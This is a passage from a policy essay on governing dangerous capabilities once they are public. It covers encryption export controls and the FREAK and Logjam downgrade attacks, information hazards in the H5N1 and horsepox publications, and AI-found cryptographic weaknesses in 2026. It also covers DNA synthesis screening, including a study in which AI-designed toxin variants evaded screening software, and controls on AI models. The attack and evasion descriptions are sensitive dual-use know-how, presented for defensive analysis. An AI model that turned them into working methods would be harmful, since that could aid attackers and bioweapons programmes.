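The controls had served both to delay and to monitor, and the government had given up the delay but kept much of the monitoring. Officials would still see new products before most buyers did, but a company could usually ship 30 days after filing a complete request unless the bureau objected. A licensing system that no longer keeps a capability from anyone may still be a good way to find out what companies are making, though a simple notice can provide some of that information at far lower cost.

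Nobody can say which pressure mattered most. A majority of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to loosen the controls, though it never reached a final vote. American firms also worried that the European Union would let its own companies export freely. The technical evidence was not enough by itself, since Doligez broke a 40-bit key more than four years before the rules changed.

### What police and spies did instead

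The National Research Council recommended keeping some export controls for a while to "buy time" for the agencies to develop new ways of investigating. It thought this research would do more for intelligence than pushing key recovery on unwilling customers. When the administration relaxed the rules, it also announced plans for an FBI technical centre to help police deal with encryption.

Investigators came to rely on several substitutes. They can study metadata, the record of who contacted whom and when, which encryption usually does not hide. They can use legal orders to get unencrypted copies of messages from a company that stores them, or break into a suspect's phone or computer to read messages before encryption or after decryption.

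Intelligence agencies could also influence the standards that everyone else uses. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden led many cryptographers to conclude that the NSA had placed a back door in a standard method for generating random numbers, and the American standards body withdrew the method the next year. In 2015, researchers found that intruders had altered the same method in network equipment made by Juniper, apparently to exploit the weakness themselves and read protected traffic.

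In *Lawful Hacking* (2014), Steven Bellovin, Matt Blaze, Sandy Clark and Susan Landau defend breaking into devices as the least bad of these options. They argue that large programs will contain security flaws for the foreseeable future, so police can use the flaws that already exist. A law requiring a wiretapping feature in every product would add new flaws for everyone, including people nobody suspects. Hacking also takes work for each target, which makes mass surveillance harder. Under their proposal, police would need a warrant and would normally report a flaw to the software's maker as soon as they acquired it. They could still use the flaw after reporting it, because makers take time to write a fix and users take longer to install it.

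Critics reply that the conditions are hard to enforce. An agency that has paid for a flaw has a reason to keep it secret, and the money supports a market that also supplies repressive governments. In 2017 attackers used EternalBlue, a leaked NSA tool that exploited a flaw in Windows, to spread the ransomware WannaCry, which disrupted hospitals across England. Hacking can also extend far beyond one suspect. In 2015 the FBI used a single warrant to hack thousands of computers in more than 100 countries while investigating a site that shared images of child abuse. Many police officials complain instead that hacking is too slow, expensive and unreliable to replace a wiretap.

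The NSA had kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret for its own use, so the case is a strong argument against keeping flaws secret and supports the rule that Bellovin and his co-authors proposed. The objection about cost is harder to answer. A small police force cannot buy what the FBI can, so lawful hacking replaces some of the access that encryption took away, mostly in important cases.

### Weak ciphers that outlived the rules

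Weakened products remained in use after the January 2000 rule ended the need for them. Servers had to support the old ciphers to communicate with older foreign browsers, and many kept that support long after those browsers had fallen out of use. In 2015 researchers found two attacks that exploited this support, called FREAK and Logjam.

When a browser connects to a secure website, it and the server first agree on which ciphers to use. An attacker who controls part of the connection, for example on a café's wireless network, can alter the opening messages so that the server receives a request for export-grade encryption. In FREAK, the server then sent a 512-bit public key, the largest size the 1992 agreement allowed. A flaw in several popular browsers made them accept this key although they had requested a stronger one. The attacker could break the key within hours using about $100 of rented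 computing, then read or change the traffic. Many servers used one such key for long periods, so breaking it once exposed many connections.

Logjam used a flaw in the connection protocol itself and a different kind of 512-bit key exchange. Most vulnerable servers shared the same prime number. After about a week of calculation on that number, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute.

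When researchers disclosed FREAK in March 2015, 36.7% of secure web servers with certificates that browsers trusted were vulnerable. Logjam affected 8.4% of the million most popular web domains. Neither attack led to large known losses, and browser makers issued fixes quickly. But the weakness had been avoidable for fifteen years. A team using 292 machines and a supercomputer had factored a 512-bit number in 1999, before the new rules took effect.

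The people exposed in 2015 included Americans, whom the controls were supposed to protect, and users too young to have heard of them. When a government lifts a restriction, it should therefore look for what companies built to comply with it. For encryption, the government could have set a date after which its own websites would refuse export-grade ciphers, and asked software makers to disable them by default.

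### How far the example carries over

This history does not show that restricting software fails in general, though people who oppose controls on AI models often cite it as proof. Encryption differs from most dangerous capabilities because it mainly protects the person who uses it. It does harm indirectly, when it stops police from reading a criminal's messages or a spy agency from learning of an attack. A pathogen, or an AI model that breaks into networks, can harm people who never chose to use it. Strong encryption was also the main defence against eavesdroppers, so the defence spread with the capability. Defenders against hacking still have to find and fix their own weaknesses, and people exposed to a released virus still need a vaccine.

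Defence was also unusually easy. Moving from a 56-bit key to a 128-bit key multiplies an attacker's search by 2^72, or nearly five billion trillion, and the user barely notices. Patching a hospital's computers or stockpiling masks gives defenders a far smaller advantage, so a government that drops controls on cyber or biological capabilities can expect a harder adjustment.

Researchers could also test the encryption controls openly. Goldberg broke a challenge key in an afternoon without harming anyone, and his result was easy to check. Biologists cannot safely make a pathogen to find out whether the controls on it have failed. Hacking is between the two, because evaluators can attack simulated networks but learn less from them than from real ones.

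The controls may also have succeeded for longer than their critics admit. The National Research Council did not estimate how long they delayed the everyday use of encryption, but if the delay was several years, the controls achieved part of what intelligence officials wanted. The public record does not show what intelligence agencies learned in that time, so nobody outside government can properly compare the benefit with the harm to businesses and users. A delay of a few years might be worth much more for a capability that could kill many people, especially if governments use it to build defences.

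By 1997, restricting exports to weak encryption denied serious adversaries very little, and it left ordinary users with encryption that a graduate student could break using borrowed computers. A restriction on AI models that can hack should also be lifted if it reaches that point. But someone would have to show that it had, for the specific capability and attackers involved, because PGP's spread abroad in 1991 is no evidence about who can use a particular AI model today.

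## Deciding what to publish after dangerous knowledge is out

Repeating dangerous knowledge that is already public may still help attackers who haven't found it or can't use it, because public knowledge can be obscure, scattered across many papers or too hard to follow. People often argue that repeating it does no harm, which is true for attackers who already have the knowledge and can use it. The same argument makes the export rule that stopped Philip Karn's disk of encryption code look absurd, because foreigners could get the same code in a book.

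### How repetition can add harm

An *information hazard* is a risk from spreading true information. Bostrom's 2011 typology sorts these hazards partly by how the information reaches people. It includes *attention hazards*, where someone points to a fact that was already available, and *template hazards*, where an example gives others something to imitate. Drawing attention to a publicly available method can be harmful because attackers have many methods to choose from, most of them useless, and an expert who publicly singles out the most dangerous one does part of their search for them.

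This has happened at least once. In an April 1999 memo about chemical and biological weapons, Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, admitted that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". That attention led a group with money and a motive to start a weapons programme. It did not by itself supply the capability, and there is no public evidence that the programme produced a usable biological weapon.

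Collecting public facts in one place can add more risk than pointing to them. Suppose a method has ten steps, each described in a different paper, and a newcomer has an 80% chance of finding and understanding each one. The chance of getting all ten right is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If a clear guide raises the chance for each step to 95%, the overall chance rises to 0.95^10, or about 60%. The guide makes success more than five times as likely even though it contains nothing new. A guide would help less with steps that depend on tacit knowledge. Simplifying a text, correcting its mistakes, or confirming which of two conflicting accounts is right has a similar effect.

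Lewis, Millett and colleagues argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2019) that security rules in biology are poorly suited to information. They want scientists to consider the hazard before doing an experiment, estimate how much the result would help good and bad actors, and disclose it in whatever way most disadvantages the bad ones. Scientists would still have many options between full publication and silence.

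Withholding information has drawbacks too. In 2013, researchers in California reported what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, but left out its genetic sequence because they believed no existing antitoxin worked against it. Other laboratories later found that a standard antitoxin did work. They might have discovered this sooner if the sequence had been published at the start.

### The bird flu papers

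In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, engineered flu viruses that carried features of H5N1 bird flu and could spread through the air between ferrets. Researchers use ferrets as stand-ins for people in flu studies. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. The teams sent their papers to Science and Nature.

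That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, asked both journals to print the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board feared a pandemic that nobody could contain, and thought most readers could understand the warning without them. Under its plan, scientists and health officials who needed the full results would get them privately.

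Many virologists objected that laboratories monitoring bird flu needed to know which genetic changes to look for. They also thought that a competent team could work out much of what the board wanted to hide, especially since Fouchier had already described his result at a conference. Private sharing was also difficult. Officials would have had to choose recipients all over the world, and export and freedom-of-information laws complicated the process. In February 2012, participants in a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication after a delay.

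At the end of March the board reversed itself. It supported Kawaoka's revised paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. By then, members had heard more about the benefits for surveillance, and Fouchier's revision made clearer that his virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. One of the dissenters, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained that officials had arranged the meeting to favour publication. Both papers had been published by the end of June.

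The reversal was partly a new judgement about the danger and partly an admission that nobody had a workable way to publish a paper with some details withheld. Some of the promised benefit did arrive. In 2012 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention issued a list of genetic changes for flu laboratories to watch for, though single changes don't reliably predict how a natural strain will behave. There is no known misuse of the papers, but that is weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because a resulting disaster would be rare in any case.

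Meanwhile, 39 flu researchers had announced in January 2012 that they would stop this kind of work for 60 days. The pause lasted a year. It could not undo what Fouchier had told the conference, but it kept laboratories from producing further results while governments wrote rules on safety and funding.

### Rebuilding horsepox

In January 2018, a paper in PLOS ONE reported that David Evans and his colleagues at the University of Alberta, working with the drug company Tonix, had rebuilt horsepox from manufactured DNA, without a sample of the virus. Horsepox is a relative of smallpox that is not known to make people seriously ill. The work weakened the assumption that, with smallpox eradicated, governments could prevent its use in an attack by guarding the known samples, which are in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia.

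The team wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, and Evans also thought governments had to accept that rebuilding such a virus was possible. A World Health Organization committee heard about the result in 2016. Supporters pointed out that the principle was already established, since other scientists had made poliovirus from its published sequence in 2002. The journal's reviewers of research with possible military uses judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

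Critics such as the biosecurity scholar Gregory Koblentz saw little need for another vaccine because vaccines safer than the original already existed. The polio precedent was weaker than supporters suggested, since the horsepox genome is almost thirty times as long. The paper also gathered information that a newcomer would otherwise have had to piece together.

Evans was right that governments needed the warning, because they could end up without vaccines if they wrongly believed that guarding two laboratories was enough. But he had given that warning more than a year before the paper came out, and it did not depend on the laboratory details. The critics therefore have the better case about publishing those details.

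Two other journals had rejected the paper. In *Horsepox synthesis*, Lewis (2018) describes its publication as a possible case of the *unilateralist's curse*: when several people can each release something on their own, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Suppose publication would be harmful, and each of ten laboratories has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it safe. The chance that at least one publishes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A scientist who knows that others have declined to publish should take that as evidence of danger. If everyone acts on the belief that someone will publish eventually, publication will happen sooner, though the belief may well be true.

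### Why software researchers publish

Someone who finds a security flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately, sets a deadline, and publishes when a fix is ready or the deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, allows 90 days. The threat of publication is useful because some makers ignore private reports. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosure made a maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix at any given moment. Publication also gives users a reason to install the fix, although attackers can use what is published to build exploits.

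Shevlane and Dafoe's work on the offence-defence balance helps explain why this works for software and when it would fail elsewhere. Publication can favour attackers or defenders, depending mainly on whether attackers would learn the information anyway, whether defenders can understand and use it, and whether there is a fix that people can deploy.

| Knowledge | Would attackers learn it anyway? | Can defenders use the detail? | Is there a fix that people can deploy? |
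|---|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a popular program | Often, because others search the same code | Yes, the maker needs it to write the fix | Usually, through an update |
| How H5N1 could spread between mammals | A few expert teams might | Yes, for surveillance, with uncertain results | Not quickly, since a new vaccine takes months |
| How to rebuild horsepox | Expert teams probably would, others much less often | A few vaccine developers can | Partly: smallpox vaccines exist, but most people have not had one |

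Shevlane and Dafoe warn AI researchers not to adopt the software security norm of disclosing vulnerabilities by default, because some misuse of AI exploits people's trust or the way institutions work, and a software update can't fix those weaknesses.

### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

AI companies had to make this kind of decision about mathematics in 2026. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government and restricted access to the findings. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery, which might have shown rivals how hard the search was.

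The companies have not broken the encryption, but VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that they believe they plausibly could with enough computing power. He adds that Google had also told the government about unexpectedly fast progress, though to a lesser extent.

Attackers may learn the withheld methods anyway. Two companies working separately reached results of this kind, so a third probably can, though it is unclear from the statement whether the two found the same weaknesses. If rivals are as close behind in mathematics as open-weight models are in hacking, the methods may stay secret for only months. But fewer attackers could afford the computing, so for now the methods would mostly help governments and other large organisations.

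Defenders can easily understand what they need to know. Cryptographers would learn a lot from the methods, but a bank or hospital only has to know which kinds of encryption to replace. Both can switch to *post-quantum cryptography*, a set of existing methods designed to resist quantum computers, which could one day solve the mathematical problems behind much of today's encryption. The new American standards for post-quantum cryptography use different mathematics, and the companies say the weaknesses do not affect these standards.

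Deploying the new encryption is the difficult part. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected moving their own systems to take several years, but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. The NSA warned on 2 December that some devices have built-in cryptography that is hard to update, so their owners may have to replace the hardware. New encryption also cannot protect the encrypted messages that, according to the NSA, adversaries are already collecting to read later.

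A rule from the cryptographer Michele Mosca (2018), in *Cybersecurity in an Era with Quantum Computers*, shows how publication affects the danger. Suppose messages must stay secret for *x* years, replacing the old encryption takes *y* years, and attackers will be able to break it in *z* years. The last message sent with the old encryption leaves in year *y* and must stay secret until year *x* + *y*, so some messages are exposed if:

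*x + y > z*

The last message is exposed for *x + y − z* years. Publishing the defence makes *y* smaller, while publishing the method of attack makes *z* smaller. These figures are invented, for records that must stay secret for ten years:

| What the finders publish | Years to replace the encryption | Years until attackers can break it | Years of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 8 | 5 |
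| The defence, with no details of the weakness | 1 | 7.5 | 3.5 |
| The defence and the method of attack | 1 | 6 | 5 |

Publishing only the defence is best here, even though it gives attackers a hint. But this depends on people acting on the warning without proof. If they doubt it and take two and a half years to act instead of one, exposure rises back to five years and withholding the method gains nothing.

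### What partial secrecy cost

The government published the defence and kept the weakness secret, but did not explain the danger clearly. The NSA described a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems. On the same day, a joint statement from the NSA and two other agencies said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Both statements can be true because the first also covered quantum computers and messages that must stay secret for years. But a reader who saw only one of them could have panicked or done nothing. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but still advised businesses to move quickly.

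*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026), a privacy researcher's account of that week, reports that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian encryption standards, posted a short statement that named no algorithms. NIST said it had reviewed research reported by Anthropic and was confident in the post-quantum standards. Soghoian thinks this research was a separate set of findings that Anthropic had published on 30 November, so the statement may not have addressed the secret findings at all. He fears a rushed upgrade that will cost more than a planned one and knock important systems offline.

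Secrecy about the weakness was also incomplete. The NSA told operators which encryption methods to remove, including some that *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes as widely used to secure websites. The software engineer Filippo Valsorda inferred from the flagged methods that the hidden discovery might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves, which computers use to agree on keys, and that it might not need a quantum computer. Foreign intelligence agencies can make the same inference. This leak was probably unavoidable, because attackers can learn where to look from any guidance that reaches millions of defenders.

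Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses and kept them secret in order to read foreign messages. Nobody outside the agency knows, but its handling of EternalBlue showed that it has a conflict of interest. Soghoian thinks the government's process for deciding whether to disclose software flaws probably does not cover attacks on mathematics.

### Whether to stop looking

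The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. The request came weeks before the public warnings (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied, and that intelligence officials feared China could steal the work. The joint statement of 5 December does not mention a pause. The agency is also considering security clearances for sensitive work and limits on what commercial AI users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*.

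The case against a pause comes from Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*. Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure when a discovery threatens systems in use and people need time to respond. But she distinguishes caution about disclosure from slowing discovery itself. Cryptographers trust a method because it has survived years of attempts to break it, and she does not think mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

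The separate discoveries at Anthropic and OpenAI support her on this point. But she does not fully answer the fear of theft. A spy cannot steal an attack that nobody has developed, so a pause could delay China if its own researchers are well behind.

Splitting the research by target makes the two positions easier to reconcile. Defenders already know enough to start replacing the old encryption, so turning its weaknesses into a complete attack would teach them little more and would create something worth stealing. Testing the replacements is much more valuable, because flaws are easiest to fix before the new methods are installed worldwide. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature method, and another on a deliberately weakened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems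 in use, so publishing them helped designers at little risk. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), commented that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at testing new methods, since the world is now choosing them.

### What to release, and in what order

Anyone who has dangerous knowledge should first tell the people who can fix the problem. For software that is the maker, and for a virus it may be vaccine developers and surveillance laboratories. Disclosure should not be limited to one government, particularly one that might benefit from leaving a weakness unfixed. The bird flu dispute also shows that a private channel for sharing this knowledge has to be set up in advance, including its recipients and legal permissions.

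The next step is to publish the defence, even where it hints at the weakness. People need to know what to replace, by when, and which systems come first. Independent experts who have seen the evidence can vouch for the warning, so operators don't have to rely on an agency that many of them distrust.

Details that help only attackers should stay private, even if a determined reader could assemble them from public sources. That includes tidy summaries and corrections of flawed instructions. If defenders need the details, the finder can give them to those defenders or publish them once a fix is in place. A decision to withhold details should have a review date, because a rival's publication or a new antitoxin can remove the reason for it.

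Finally, someone has to keep correcting false reassurance as the facts change. "No immediate threat" is accurate for a payment that goes through in seconds, but a hospital whose records must stay private for decades could conclude that it can wait. The hospital needs to know that someone may be copying its encrypted records now, and that replacing the encryption later will not protect those copies.

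## Moving controls to the steps an attacker still needs

Someone who has downloaded an AI model, or read how to rebuild a virus, usually needs several other things to hurt anyone. The scientists who rebuilt horsepox worked from a published sequence, but they still had to buy the DNA. A *bottleneck* is a step that an attacker still needs, that few suppliers control, and that someone can monitor or block. After an irreversible release, governments and companies can move their controls to the bottlenecks that remain.

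### Testing a possible bottleneck

Planners can begin by listing what an attacker still needs after obtaining the model or method. This usually includes materials, computing power, somewhere to download or run the model, money, and a route to the target. Most of these are poor places for a control, and four tests help identify the exceptions.

A control should apply to a step the attacker needs. A planner can check this by asking what an attacker would do after a refusal. If the attacker could go to another shop, the control would only delay them by a few hours. Few suppliers should control the step, because all of them have to cooperate. Those suppliers also need information that distinguishes an attacker from an ordinary customer. The control should not burden legitimate users more than it benefits everyone else.

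| What the attacker needs | Is it necessary? | Are there few suppliers? | Can the supplier see misuse? | Cost to legitimate users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-to-order DNA | Usually, to build a virus from its sequence | Fairly few | Yes, from the order and the buyer | Low |
| Computing power for a very large model | Yes, but the amount needed falls | Few large cloud companies, many hardware sellers | Partly when rented, hardly at all when owned | High if everyone must prove who they are |
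| A website to download the model from | Only until the attacker has a copy | Few large sites, but anyone can share a file | Yes, for models built for abuse | Low for narrow removals, high for general bans |
| A way to pay | Only for paid services | Few card companies | Sometimes | Moderate, since honest customers can lose service |
| An audience, for a fake sexual image | Yes, to humiliate someone publicly | Few large platforms | Yes, once someone reports it | Moderate, since platforms may remove lawful posts |

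A control can be worthwhile despite mediocre results on most of these tests, but not if attackers can easily do without the step it covers. Such a control burdens honest users and delays hardly any attackers.

### Screening orders for DNA

Made-to-order DNA is the strongest candidate for controls in the table. The think tank IFP calls it the most promising point of intervention in biology, because an order shows both what someone wants and who they are. Yet IFP counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on DNA synthesis security.

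The review *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two parts of screening. Software compares the ordered DNA, and the protein it would produce, with databases of known pathogens, toxins and other sequences of concern, and sends close matches to a person for review. The company also screens the customer by checking whether the institution is genuine, whether the buyer is who they claim to be, and whether the stated research makes sense. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous virus, so the sequence alone often isn't enough to decide whether to fill an order.

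Companies began screening gene synthesis orders before any government required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces American practice to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002 and describes what followed as a series of reactions by companies and the government. Members of an industry group, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, now follow a common protocol, but some sellers do not screen at all.

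The United States regulates purchases of synthetic DNA through conditions on research funding. In April 2024 the White House published a framework under which scientists with federal life-science funding could buy synthetic DNA, or machines that make it, only from companies that screen orders. A year later President Trump ordered a replacement within 90 days, and ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government's page on the old rules, said that agencies would revise or replace them. In July 2026 Congress's researchers still could not determine whether the White House had finished the new rules, according to Legis1 (2026).

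A new U.S. policy on DNA screening had appeared by 23 November 2026, when Newsroom America listed it in a summary of technology news. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, considers the system workable for federally funded science. It says that only Congress can extend the system to other buyers, and that the legal text to do so already exists. The policy doesn't cover private companies or people who spend their own money, and an attacker is more likely to be among them than among federal grantees. The policy may still reach some of these buyers indirectly, since a supplier that wants grantees' business may find it simplest to screen every order.

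The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member states must approve. Britain has published guidance, and New Zealand has its own initiative. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread screening faster than diplomacy, because foreign suppliers that want to sell in the United States would have to comply. This is plausible for large exporters, but small suppliers that never sell to Americans would have no such incentive.

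### A test with AI-designed proteins

Screening software that looks for known sequences may miss the new ones that AI can now design. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and their colleagues reported a test of this software in Science. They used publicly available AI tools to generate roughly 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and ran the DNA sequences for them through the programs that DNA suppliers use. They made none of the proteins, so they don't know how many variants would have been harmful.

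Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports that the software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the variants. Ticong (2025), in *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*, reports that one program flagged only about 23% of the variants, and that average detection rose to 72% after most of the software makers upgraded their products. Science News puts the miss rate after the upgrades at only about 3%. The two figures probably describe different groups of variants, because Ticong adds that the upgraded programs caught nearly all of the most hazardous designs. A missed variant matters less if the protein would not have worked.

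Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes how researchers worked quietly for ten months on a patch, which went to DNA suppliers around the world before the paper made the problem public.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder follow-up test of four upgraded programs, using much shorter stretches of the redesigned DNA. Two programs worked reliably down to 50 nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA, without further changes. The 2024 framework had called for screening at 200 nucleotides at first and 50 by October 2026. Newer versions of the other two programs improved, but scores at 50 nucleotides still ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, on a scale where 1 means perfect sorting and 0 means no better than chance.

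These results are encouraging, but Wittmann and colleagues tested only designs that at least three of the four programs had caught at full length in the earlier study, so the results are weak evidence about designs that most programs had missed. They also expect matching against known sequences to stop working if AI learns to design harmful proteins that barely resemble natural ones, though laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that current tools can't do this reliably. If that changes, screeners would have to predict what a sequence does, and no software that can do so is ready for use. The research therefore supports relying on current screening methods for now, while funding their replacement before they fail.

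It is also hard to tell how many attacks screening has prevented. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA supplier, told reporters that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Screening may deter people, or very few may want to try. Either way, screening can be worth its cost, because it is cheap and one successful attack could be catastrophic. But it will do little against a state that can make its own DNA. Ticong quotes the bioengineer Drew Endy, who worries that attention to software flaws distracts from secret state weapons programmes.

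### Export controls after the weights are public

AI models have no ingredient as easy to monitor as DNA. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce the risk after developers publish weights, but only if they target the right chokepoints. Requiring a licence for a file that anyone can download would achieve little, as the United States learned with encryption. A government can still control things that have not been copied, such as advanced chips, unpublished weights, and access to models on a developer's servers.

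In January 2025, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security tried to control unpublished weights. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* created a licensing requirement for closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but exempted open-weight models. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* says the bureau exempted them because published models cannot be contained, and that it does not currently enforce the requirement.

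On 12 June 2026 the department went further and controlled access to two models whose weights had never left Anthropic. It told Anthropic that exporting Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5 to any foreign person, including those in the United States, required a licence. Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. The department later eased the restriction.

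The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the department's letter. One is a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule that lets the department require a licence when it sees a risk of use by foreign military intelligence. It is unclear how far either applies to a hosted model. As Tech Policy Press points out, export law is based on an item crossing a border, but here only access to the capability crossed, not the weights.

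Hosted access to Mythos 5 did well on three of the tests for a bottleneck. Nobody could get the model without going through Anthropic or stealing it, Anthropic was the only supplier, and it could see every request. The directive failed the test of burden on legitimate users, mainly because it depended on nationality, which Anthropic could not see. A rule based on payment details, account behavior and user requests, all of which a provider can see, would have been much easier to apply without shutting everyone out, though it would not have identified every foreigner.

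The directive also shows how narrow this control is. It could delay anyone who needed Mythos 5 in particular, but it had no effect on models people could already download. Just Security argues that extending export controls to open-weight models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a copy, which would end open access, and would do little about domestic misuse.

### Hardware, cloud companies and model-sharing sites

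Large open-weight models still need expensive computers, which may give defenders some extra time. The memory required depends mainly on the number of parameters (individual weights) and on how precisely the computer stores each one:

*size in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8*

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters. At the usual 16 bits each, they take up about 1,506 gigabytes, close to the 1,508 that Cornelißen (2026) gives for the full model in *GLM-5.3*. Users can shrink the files by rounding the parameters, but rounding too much makes the model worse.

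| Version of GLM-5.3 | Approximate bits per parameter | Size | What it takes to load it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 16 | 1,508 GB | A cluster of specialised chips |
| Moderately compressed | 5 | 467 GB | A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory, for a little over €10,000 |
| Most compressed | 2.3 | 217 GB | Still far more memory than a gaming graphics card has, with a clear loss of quality |

A price of €10,000 excludes many teenagers and petty criminals, but not a ransomware gang. The Mac would have little spare memory and would be slow compared with a cluster, but nobody would see what its owner did with it. Pan and Cheng (2025) warn in *Unleashing AI for Peace* that this lack of visibility makes work on weapons of mass destruction harder to detect.

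Controls on ordinary computers would fail most of the tests. Film editors and scientists buy the same machines, sellers cannot tell how a buyer will use them, and an attacker can rent instead. Z.ai also published a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, whose 320 billion parameters take up only about 200 gigabytes of memory at 5 bits each, so a limit strict enough to affect it would restrict many more honest buyers.

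Rented computing is easier to control, but how much a company can control depends on what it rents out. A company that runs GLM-5.3 for its customers can read their requests, filter them and close accounts. One that rents out bare machines sees a name, a payment and how hard the machines are working. It usually can't see which model a customer is running, and many customers choose such a service because they want that privacy.

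American rules for cloud companies have mostly concerned people who train models. A proposal to make these companies report foreign customers who train very powerful models never took effect. BIS's January 2025 *AI Diffusion Rule* listed warning signs for companies that help certain foreign customers train a controlled model. Neither would catch a criminal who rents machines to run GLM-5.3, which takes far less computing than training it did.

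Z.ai's licence requires any company that offers models as a service and has revenue above $10 billion in twelve months to pass Z.ai's safety review before it uses GLM-5.3 commercially. This could improve safeguards at the largest cloud companies, but it leaves out small hosts, which attackers who want to avoid scrutiny are more likely to choose. A better rule would depend on what a host offers rather than its size. For example, it could require any host that serves a model with strong hacking ability to keep records, investigate reports of abuse and verify its heaviest users.

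Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends focusing on the companies that provide access to models, and dropping export controls that do not achieve their aims. Focusing on providers is sensible for misuse that passes through them, but it does not help against someone who has a copy of the model at home.

Sites where people share models have a narrower role. They can't recall a model, as Meta found with LLaMA, but they can make one built for abuse harder for casual users to find. Payment companies can push them to do this. In May 2025 Civitai, a popular site for image models, banned content that shows real people after pressure from payment processors. But such pressure can also remove lawful material, and card companies answer to nobody for that.

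### Punishing the use instead of removing the tool

If nobody can remove a tool, a government can still punish people who use it to do harm, and it can make companies take down the results. The United States did both for sexual images published without consent in the Take It Down Act, signed on 19 May 2025. The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image of an identifiable person, whether it is a real photograph or an AI-made fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a child. Threatening to publish an image can also be a crime.

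Since 19 May 2026, platforms where users post content have had 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request from the victim. They must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can take action against platforms that don't comply.

The law limits the spread of fake images rather than access to image models, which already run on phones. Someone who wants to humiliate a classmate publicly needs other people to see the picture, and a few large platforms reach most of them. The platform doesn't have to detect the fake, because the victim reports it. But the victim has to find it first, and the 48 hours allowed for removal is long enough for many people to save a copy.

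The Act's publication offence does not cover images that their maker keeps private, and its removal duty excludes email. Civil liberties groups warned that people would use false requests to remove lawful posts. Platforms have a reason to comply without checking carefully, because they risk a penalty for leaving an image up but are protected if they remove one in good faith.

It is too early to tell whether fewer people now publish these images, because the removal duty has applied for little more than six months. Totals of removals or prosecutions will also be hard to interpret. If removals double, platforms may be responding better, or people may be making twice as many fakes. An annual survey that asked teenagers the same questions would be better evidence, as would measurements of how long images stay online after a report.

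This approach suits harms that society can limit after they begin and that are committed by people who fear being caught. Many people who make fake images probably have that fear, because they know their victims and have ordinary lives to lose. The threat of prison would matter much less to someone prepared to start a pandemic, and platforms can't remove a virus as they can an image.

### How bottlenecks fail

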